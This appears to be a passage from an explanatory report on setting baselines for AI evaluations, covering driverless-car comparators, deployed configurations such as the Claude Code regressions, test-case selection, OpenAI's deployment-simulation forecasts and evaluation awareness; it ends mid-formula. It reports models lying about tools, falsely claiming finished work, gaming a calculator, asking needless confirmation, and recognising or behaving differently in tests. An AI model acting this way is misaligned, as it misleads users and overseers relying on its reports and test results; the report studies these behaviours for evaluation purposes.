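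In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues separate the question of how automated cars affect safety on today's roads from the question of what society may expect of a machine that never drives drunk. They cite an earlier attempt to estimate the crash rate of a sober, rested and attentive "model driver" by adjusting overall crash rates with findings from studies of everyday driving. For a city deciding whether driverless taxis reduce injuries, the average for human drivers is the right comparison, but beating that average doesn't establish that the taxis are as safe as they ought to be.

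Another objection is that a human-driven car always contains someone who can be hurt, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across several operators. Someone was injured in 65.6% of human crashes and 28.1% of driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 points. Counting only driverless cars with people in them cut the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of it. These figures measure the severity of crashes rather than their frequency. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82%. This supports the direction of the result, but empty cars still explain part of the injury figure.

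Severity can also be hard to match because towing, which police and researchers often treat as a sign of a serious crash, means something different for automated cars. Operators recover any car that cannot resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

Some critics doubt the evidence because so much of it comes from Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the expert Henry Liu, who said he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" of the subject. The article responds that Waymo's cars do 80% to 90% better on many measures of harm. The Insurance Institute's study is a stronger reply because outsiders chose the method and used a less favourable human rate for San Francisco, though it still relies on mileage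 that Waymo reports. Rival companies can't be compared because operators other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes the lack of a common measure to inconsistent reporting. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the cities studied, but it doesn't apply to other companies' cars.

Critics have less reason to suspect a comparator that was published in advance. In their paper on scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues recommend releasing the human crash rates, the outcomes to study and the planned adjustments while a fleet has driven few or no miles. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Waymo's researchers, does something similar for motorways by setting out human crash rates for future assessments.

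### When the status quo already includes AI

Current practice changes even as it is being used as a baseline. Newer cars brake automatically in some emergencies, so their drivers crash less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer. As older cars leave the road, the second comparison comes closer to describing current practice.

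In offices, the change can be faster and harder to see. Suppose the retailer finds that many of its staff already use a chatbot to draft replies, so their 90% score was achieved with AI help. If they score 86% without the chatbot, the agent's advantage is six points over staff working without AI but only two over staff as they work now. A manager deciding whether to buy the agent needs the two-point figure, while someone studying how much AI has changed customer service needs the six-point one. The record of a human baseline should therefore include the date and the AI tools people used.

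When testing for dangerous capabilities, a company can compare a model with what was possible at a fixed date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. Under this policy, a model reaches the "High" level of biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024.

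A fixed baseline date keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. If each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 5% relative to the model before it, each step looks minor, but after ten models the chance has risen by 63%. However, the test becomes harder to run each year, because testers need a control group that works without AI and ordinary search engines now offer AI-written answers. The test also measures all the risk added since 2021, which may be much larger than the risk added by releasing one more model today.

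When OpenAI decides on safeguards under the framework, its internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' current models. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it remains more protective than the rival. A rival's release can therefore change how much protection OpenAI requires, but it does not affect the comparison with 2021. The conditions limit this effect, though they depend on OpenAI's own assessment of the overall risk.

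OpenAI still uses the framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). In August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company applied it to a forthcoming model, Astra, and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in cybersecurity. The April 2025 version defines that level as a fixed requirement with no reference year. A model can reach it by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

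## Setting up the system as it will be used

Whichever comparator the retailer chooses, its own side of the comparison is the agent in one particular configuration. If customers get a different configuration, the retailer has compared its human staff with an agent that nobody uses. The test and the released agent can differ in nine places:

| Part of the configuration | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
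| Model version | A dated version that the tester chose | A label such as "latest", which the developer can point at a newer version |
| Reasoning effort, or how long the model works on a problem before answering | High, because testers want good answers | Medium, because customers won't wait |
| System instructions | The draft from early March | That draft plus every later edit |
| Tools | A copy of the order database that always replies | A live database that is sometimes slow |
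| Memory | Empty at the start of each case | Earlier messages and notes on past visits |
| Filters | Off | On, blocking some requests and replies |
| Sampling settings | Temperature of zero, for steadier scores | Whatever the product sends |
| Client software | A script that sends requests straight to the model | A chat window that shortens long conversations |
| Serving provider | The model developer's own service | A cheaper company running the same model |

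Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters, memory and past interactions. Evaluators also have to isolate the test from live systems. The retailer, for instance, can't pay out real money during a test, so it needs simulated tools, which the next section covers.

Even the computer an agent works on can affect its score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Its set-up shut down an agent's workspace as soon as the agent exceeded the computing resources specified for the task. Infrastructure errors caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

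Sampling settings that suit one model can be wrong for another. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that anyone can download, users often reported odd benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of these reports to wrong sampling settings. The company's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode and a fixed cutoff that excludes unlikely words. A tester who set the temperature to zero to get steadier scores would be testing the model at a setting that Moonshot's customers never get in that mode.

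### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds instructions, tools and its own way of handling the conversation to a Claude model, so it can get worse even when the model stays the same. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

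On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, with much less delay on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a menu for choosing the effort, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change.

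On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code stores the model's earlier reasoning. The program normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made a particular edit. To make it quicker and cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, engineers set the program to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the program also cleared the reasoning at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and believes it also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

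The last change came on 16 April, together with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. Anthropic added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Combined with other edits to the instructions, this made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The timing of the three changes helps explain why the problem was hard to see. The lower effort setting and the memory bug were both active for twelve days, and none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. Each change affected a different group of users, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. In early March, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced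 the reported problems.

Part of the reason was that many employees were using a build of Claude Code made for testing new features, while customers had the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the memory bug. One, which ran only inside the company, concerned message queuing. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public build. The faulty code had already passed several human and automated reviews as well as automated tests, and finding the cause took more than a week. To see the bug, a tester had to install the customers' version and also leave a session idle for an hour before returning to it.

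Anthropic had tested the instruction about length internally for several weeks, and its evaluations had shown no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single evaluation is poor evidence of the average loss across all users' work, but it does show that the earlier tests were too narrow. On the retailer's 400 cases, a three-point drop would be 12 cases. If all 12 were disputed refunds, a test made up of order-status questions would miss every one.

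InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* overstates the problem when it concludes that Anthropic's evaluations and staff use caught none of the three changes. The tests showed a small loss from the change in effort, but the company judged it worth the gain in speed, a decision it later called "the wrong tradeoff". Even when a good baseline reveals a loss, someone has to decide how large a loss users will accept.

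Some users had logs, which are better evidence than impressions. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms Laurenzo reported fit the causes Anthropic found. Logs like these make a useful baseline because they come from the configuration the user actually had.

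In response, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system instructions, keep testing the effect of individual lines, and use instructions written for one model only with that model. Any change that might trade away intelligence will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release. The company is also improving its automated code review. Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when given the faulty change and all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

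Baseline scores for the model alone would have stayed the same throughout. Anthropic reports that its API, which other companies' programs use to call the models, was unaffected. A tester who sent coding problems straight to Opus 4.6 with the effort set to high would have bypassed the new default, the memory bug and the instruction about length. The scores would have been accurate, but they would not have reflected what programmers were experiencing in Claude Code.

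An AI system can use more than one model. According to InfoQ, users complained that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. A configuration record should name every model the system calls.

### Default settings or the best settings

To forecast ordinary use, a tester should use the product's default settings, even if users can easily switch to better ones. When Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, it told users about the change and gave them an easy way to undo it, yet most left it alone. If a fifth of users choose high effort, the tester can score both settings and weight them by their share of use, as with tasks.

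The retailer's customers can't change the agent's settings, but its engineers can, and they will probably rewrite the instructions many times before release. The baseline should include whatever tuning ends up in the released agent.

Testers who want to estimate the most a model can do have to elicit its best performance. A safety team that wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into computers has to assume that the criminals will try many prompts, add their own tools and pay for high reasoning effort. If the model refuses at its default settings, the team has learned little about what it can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science observes that more reasoning effort generally costs more and improves results, especially in fields such as advanced mathematics. It asks evaluators to report the effort they used, and to record whether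 the model's safeguards were on or off and why. The best score that testers find shows only that the model can do at least that much, and someone with more time may get more out of it.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. If engineers keep rewriting the agent's instructions until it passes the 400 cases used for the final score, the instructions will partly fit those cases. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside a few cases for exploration, using 70–80% for tuning and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. The retailer could use 4 cases for exploration, 300 for tuning and 96 for the final score. But a score from 96 cases is much less precise than one from 400, so it would be better to write new cases for tuning and keep all 400 for the measurement.

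### Realistic tests and comparable tests

A realistic configuration must change whenever the product does, and each change makes the new score harder to compare with the old one. Developers' published scores have the same problem. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* follows Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The company tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks with three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged the results of 25 runs.

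Each set-up may have suited the model being tested at the time. Averaging more runs makes a score steadier and shouldn't systematically raise or lower it, but changing the tools, tasks or reasoning settings can. The difference between two of these scores therefore combines the improvement in the model with the effects of the new set-up, which can be large. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results, has a huge influence on tests of agents, especially when the model is weak.

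The Network suggests keeping the scoring constant and choosing how far to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. Testers who want to know whether one prompt works better than another on a given model should hold everything else constant. If they want to know what each model can do, identical prompts can be unfair, since a prompt that suits one model may work poorly on another.

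Suppose the retailer is considering moving its agent to a new model. The present agent scores 92%. The new model scores 87% with the present instructions and 94% after engineers rewrite them. The retailer should use the 87% figure if it plans to change only the model, and the 94% figure if it will also have the instructions rewritten. It can compare all three scores because the tests used the same cases and graders. But to find out which model is better, it should also spend as long improving the old model's instructions, which might raise that model's score to 94% too.

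Testers still need to use some judgement, because an unchanged grader may not treat two systems equally. For example, a grader that searches for the words "refund declined" would miss a refusal if the new model writes "we can't refund this order". Comparing systems across companies is even harder. Singapore AISI lists it as an open problem because results depend so heavily on where and how each system works.

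### The same model from different providers

Many companies sell access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They all list a given model under the same name, so it is easy to forget that the provider is part of the configuration. According to Epoch AI, faults and instability at the provider are the biggest source of errors in evaluations, particularly for new models.

Moonshot AI found widespread differences between its official service for the Kimi models and other companies' services for the same models, and it published a test that buyers can run themselves. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of requests to a provider and compares the responses with a baseline from the official service. It checks whether the model called a tool when it should have and whether the call was in the right form. Moonshot sells access to its own models,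 so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with other sellers.

vLLM is a widely used free program for running models. In *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the vLLM blog, an engineer describes running Moonshot's test of 4,000 requests on Kimi K2. The model had made 1,286 successful tool calls on the official service, with none malformed, but it made only 218 successful calls on vLLM. A refund agent running on that vLLM set-up would probably have left most of its refunds unpaid.

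The model's weights were fine, but vLLM had silently dropped a setting that adds a marker to show where the assistant's reply begins, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it. vLLM also turned empty messages into stray text in the prompt and discarded valid tool calls whose labels lacked an expected prefix. After repairs, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still malformed, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with an extra component and corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model reads them. The official score therefore measures the model together with Moonshot's software.

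Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, isolated the effect of the software that runs a model. They compared five such programs with a reference version, holding the weights, prompts, sampling settings and hardware constant. On a set of school mathematics problems, one small reasoning model scored from 61.9% to 78.5% depending on the program. A larger model varied by only 0.09 points on the same problems, so the effect on one model is a poor guide to the effect on another. The small model's vulnerability to prompts designed to make it misbehave also varied, by 8.9 points. Some of the differences came from default settings that users can correct, and others from small numerical differences that build up as the software works faster.

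Research papers often don't name the software used to run a language model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Pape and colleagues screened about 35,000 papers and found that, among those that ran language models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the software. They also found that changing a single component inside one such program altered the generated text for 39–55% of prompts. Altered text can still be correct, so these percentages overstate the practical effect.

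Commercial services vary as well. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Scores on a competition mathematics test ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. (The paper's abstract gives a gap of 12.5 points, which its results table does not support.) Six of the services ran the model at lower numerical precision, which is cheaper, and on average they scored nine points below the full-precision ones. The amount of text the model could handle reliably also varied, from about 90,000 to 130,000 tokens (word fragments). A retailer whose agent reads long order histories would want to know that limit before choosing the cheapest service.

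A provider's version of a model can differ from the original without being worse. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, repeatedly sent 12 fixed prompts to a DeepSeek model through its official service and six other routes. Responses from all six showed statistically clear differences from the official ones, but the size of the difference had little relation to accuracy on a set of hard science questions. The retailer can use a test for differences to detect that a provider has altered something, but can learn whether the change matters for refunds only by testing its own cases.

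A service's behaviour can also change after the retailer has signed up. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) includes the time of measurement in its definition of a hosted model, along with the version, provider, context limit and reliability. The paper did not measure the quality of answers, but faults in Anthropic's own infrastructure in 2025, described in a later section, show that quality can change over time too. The Network recommends trying a few cases first, comparing the results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. The retailer's best check is to run the same 400 cases, with the same settings, on the official service and on the provider it plans to use.

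### Matching the configuration to the question

The retailer might need any of these configurations at some point, but a score from one row is poor evidence for answering the question in another.

| Question | Configuration to test | A set-up that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How will customers fare with the agent? | The public version at its default settings, with its real instructions, memory, filters and provider | Sending the cases straight to the model |
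| What is the most that the model can do? | The best prompts and tools that testers can find, at high reasoning effort, with filters off if attackers could get round them | Stopping when the model fails at its default settings |
| Has one change, such as a new instruction or provider, affected the agent? | The agent with and without the change, and everything else identical | Updating the chat window between the two tests |
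| Which of two models should the agent use? | Each model with instructions tuned for it, after equal effort, within the retailer's limits on cost and delay | Giving both models instructions written for one of them |

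## Choosing test cases that represent real use

Once the retailer has settled on the configuration, it needs requests to send to the agent. It could take them from a public benchmark, write them itself, pick the hardest ones from its January trial, sample that trial at random, or ask people to act as customers.

| Source of cases | Example for the refund agent | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
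| Public benchmark | Sierra's retail tasks | Comparing models cheaply | Another shop's policy and customers |
| Written scenarios | A customer claims to be from head office | Situations that have not happened yet | Limited by what the writer thinks of |
| Hard cases from real use | Disputes that the January agent got wrong | Finding faults and checking repairs | No information on how often the faults occur |
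| Uniform sample of real use | Every 50th conversation from the trial | Estimating how often faults occur | Very rare faults seldom appear |
| Field trial | Fifty people with something to return | Seeing how people react over a whole conversation | Slow, small and somewhat artificial |

Public benchmarks are the usual starting point because they are ready to use and come with other systems' scores. But those scores are usually for a model alone. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 180 transcripts in which the same verification scaffold raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged.

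The ARIA 0.1 pilot shows how much the source of test cases can matter. NIST (2025) tested chatbots with scripted prompts, with testers who tried to make the chatbots break their rules, and with field testers who used them much as they might at home. The field testers planned a meal or trip, or asked about a television series without wanting to learn the ending, and could send as many messages as they liked.

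Annotators judged 508 of the conversations, and NIST published example scores on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. Based on the annotators' ratings, one meal planner scored 6.30 with scripted prompts but 3.56 with field testers, while a travel planner scored 0.72 with scripted prompts and 3.06 with field testers. The scripts made the meal planner look riskier than it was in the field trial and the travel planner look safer. The meal planner's script had only eight prompts, and one was a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". The comparisons are rough because the annotators' ratings covered more questions in the field trial than in the scripted test. The field testers were also following instructions and didn't have to eat the meals they planned.

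### Why hard cases can't give a failure rate

Suppose the retailer collects 100 disputes that the January agent got wrong and runs the March agent on them, and it fails 40. The engineers have 40 failures to investigate, but they can't conclude that the agent will fail 40% of customers with a dispute, because they picked these cases for being hard. To work out the overall failure rate, they would also need to know how common such cases are and how often the agent fails on all other requests. If cases like these make up 2% of requests, and the agent fails on 1% of the others, the overall rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.8%.

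Picking cases that an earlier version failed also makes the new version look better than it is. Answers vary from run to run, so some of January's failures were bad luck. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of handling any request correctly. It will fail about 100 of 1,000 requests, and if the retailer runs the same agent again on those 100, it will pass about 90. Comparing 0% with 90% would suggest a large improvement, even though the agent hasn't changed. Real failures are less random, but they distort the comparison in the same direction. The retailer should therefore rerun the January agent on the hard cases and compare the March agent's score with that second score.

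OpenAI has measured how well hard cases predict behaviour in real use. Its reports on new models include results on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares these results with what happened after release. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use the same behaviour fell from 35.2 to 19.7 cases per 100,000 replies. On extremism, neither model gave unsafe answers to the challenging prompts, but the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies.

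### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published an alternative called Deployment Simulation, which uses conversations with the current model to forecast how often the next model will misbehave.

1. Take a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
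3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

The retailer could do this with its January trial. If a customer wrote "the parcel came on the 3rd, not the 1st", the retailer would keep the conversation through that message and have the March agent reply. The test would then include customers' real spelling, half-explained problems and changes of mind, which staff rarely think to put into cases they write.

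The method covers only the next reply. A user's later messages responded to the old model's answers, so they may make no sense after a different answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, taken from the deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A model from the same series graded the replies. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, including hateful content, claiming to have finished work that wasn't done, and lying about tools. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and first removed identifying information. They also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results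 describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI could not have used these revised forecasts when deciding whether to release the model. The team studied GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only in retrospect.

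### How accurate the forecasts were

Before a release, a developer wants to know which problems will get worse. In 13 cases across the three releases, a behaviour covered by the challenging prompts became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they drew no unsafe answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, both methods did little better than chance, with 8 correct for the simulation and 9 for the challenging prompts.

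Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but on average it was no more accurate. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This breakdown favours the simulation, because assuming no change is certain to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for the first group. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in that group.

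| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which was almost exactly right. Anyone who had assumed the old rate would continue would have missed the rise. But the simulation also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, and they instead became more common.

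The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model does sums with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using the old rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only about three. The same behaviour is also the method's best success at finding something new. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before that release. However, this is a single, fairly common fault, so it is weak evidence that the search would catch others.

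OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. With that accuracy, a developer could tell a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies from one that occurs 100 times, but could easily miss a rise of 30%.

### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product or because the sampled conversations differ from the ones the new model will have. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again. If it misbehaved at a different rate the second time, the environment caused the difference. They then measured the effect of the sample by comparing how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's.

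Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software used in ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. The two kinds of error can cancel out, so a forecast can be right by luck.

The retailer can use this check. Before it tests the March agent, it should replay the January agent on the January conversations. If that agent wrongly refused 6% of real customers but only 2% of replayed ones, the replay is missing something, perhaps the slow order database.

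Behaviour varied from week to week even when the model was unchanged. For a typical behaviour, the variation within one deployment was larger than the change between consecutive deployments, although the biggest changes came with new models. Users' changing requests may not be the only cause, because OpenAI was also editing its system instructions during these months. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been better. This variation makes it risky for the retailer to rely on one unusual month. A January trial, for example, comes just after Christmas and probably contains far more returns of unwanted presents than a June sample.

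### Simulating the tools

A model can answer a chat message using little more than the conversation, but an agent's next step also depends on what it finds outside the conversation. If the March agent looks up an order that the January agent never opened, the old record won't contain the result, and the test can't retrieve it from the live systems because it has to stay isolated from them.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model produce the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the second model four aids:

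- the original session, so that a repeated request gets the same result as before
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool requests and responses
- read-only access to network services

A judge built on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for real in 11.6% of cases. With all four aids, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues do not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's real sessions.

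The second model could make up a plausible but wrong delivery date, which could change whether the customer is owed a refund. The retailer should therefore answer the agent's lookups from a frozen copy of its order records and use a language model only when the copy has no answer. It should also keep the errors and timeouts from the original conversations. Williams and colleagues found these worth reproducing because models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

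### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The conversations come from people who agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time. An outsider can therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common, but shouldn't put much weight on a small difference between two models.

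A companion study, Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), covers 19 behaviours and five models, adding o3 and GPT-5. It found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The method failed for six behaviours closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

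Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which can reveal whether it knew that a statement was false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on misalignment behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that creates artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Ordinary chats may reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or both methods may mostly measure everyday failures, such as inventing facts or following instructions badly. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. Their grader was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured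 its own family.

If a retailer has not run its own trial, last year's chats between its customers and staff are a better substitute than WildChat. They come from its own customers and cover its own products and policy, although people may write differently when they know they are talking to a machine.

### Testing realism by asking the model

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, or its reasoning that it is being tested. Testers can use it to check how realistic their cases are. If a model can easily tell test cases from real conversations, the two differ in some way that could also affect its behaviour.

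Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.38% of production conversations as tests, 5.12% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests, depending on the type. The traditional tests included mathematics, programming and scenarios designed to provoke deception. Their format often showed that they were tests, for example through exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

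A realistic set of test cases should therefore score about 5% on this measure, since real users also quiz the model and paste in homework. However, the close match between real and simulated conversations comes from the easiest situation, in which GPT-5.2 was responding within its own past conversations. Forecasting a new model's behavior is harder because the forecast has to start from conversations that an older model helped to write.

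Those older replies can affect whether a conversation seems like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that which model had written the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in judgements of whether a real conversation was a test. Replacing up to nine of the latest messages did not remove the effect. The paper recommends using real conversations from the same family of models, which is another reason to prefer the retailer's January trial to WildChat if the new agent uses a similar model.

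The same study found that newer models recognise tests better. It measured how often a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation; guessing would give 50%. The 12 models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. A newer model may recognise test cases that last year's model rated as realistic, so testers have to repeat the check with each new model.

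Making a test environment more realistic helps only up to a point, because the task itself can reveal that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that the UK government's AI Security Institute built to closely imitate Claude Code. The researchers ran ordinary coding tasks in it and asked Claude models to distinguish the resulting sessions from real ones. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, all the models could tell that the session was more test-like than real work.

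Souly and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable, since models are probably not yet doing such high-stakes work. It is also less of a problem if the same tasks turn up in real use, because the model would be suspicious there too. For the retailer, most of the clues are in the setting and are easy to remove, such as a customer called "Test User" or an order number of 12345.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 identified every sample from a standard programming benchmark as a test, but it never mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning while solving the problems. In tests designed to provoke scheming, such remarks appeared in 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. High recognition rates are therefore a reason to doubt a test, but they don't prove that the model behaved differently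 in it.

### How awareness can raise a later score

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a new version that is better at spotting tests will get a better score even if its behaviour in use is the same. Let *a* be the share of test cases that the model recognises, *r* its misbehaviour rate in those cases and *m* its rate in the others. The rate that the tester measures is

measured rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

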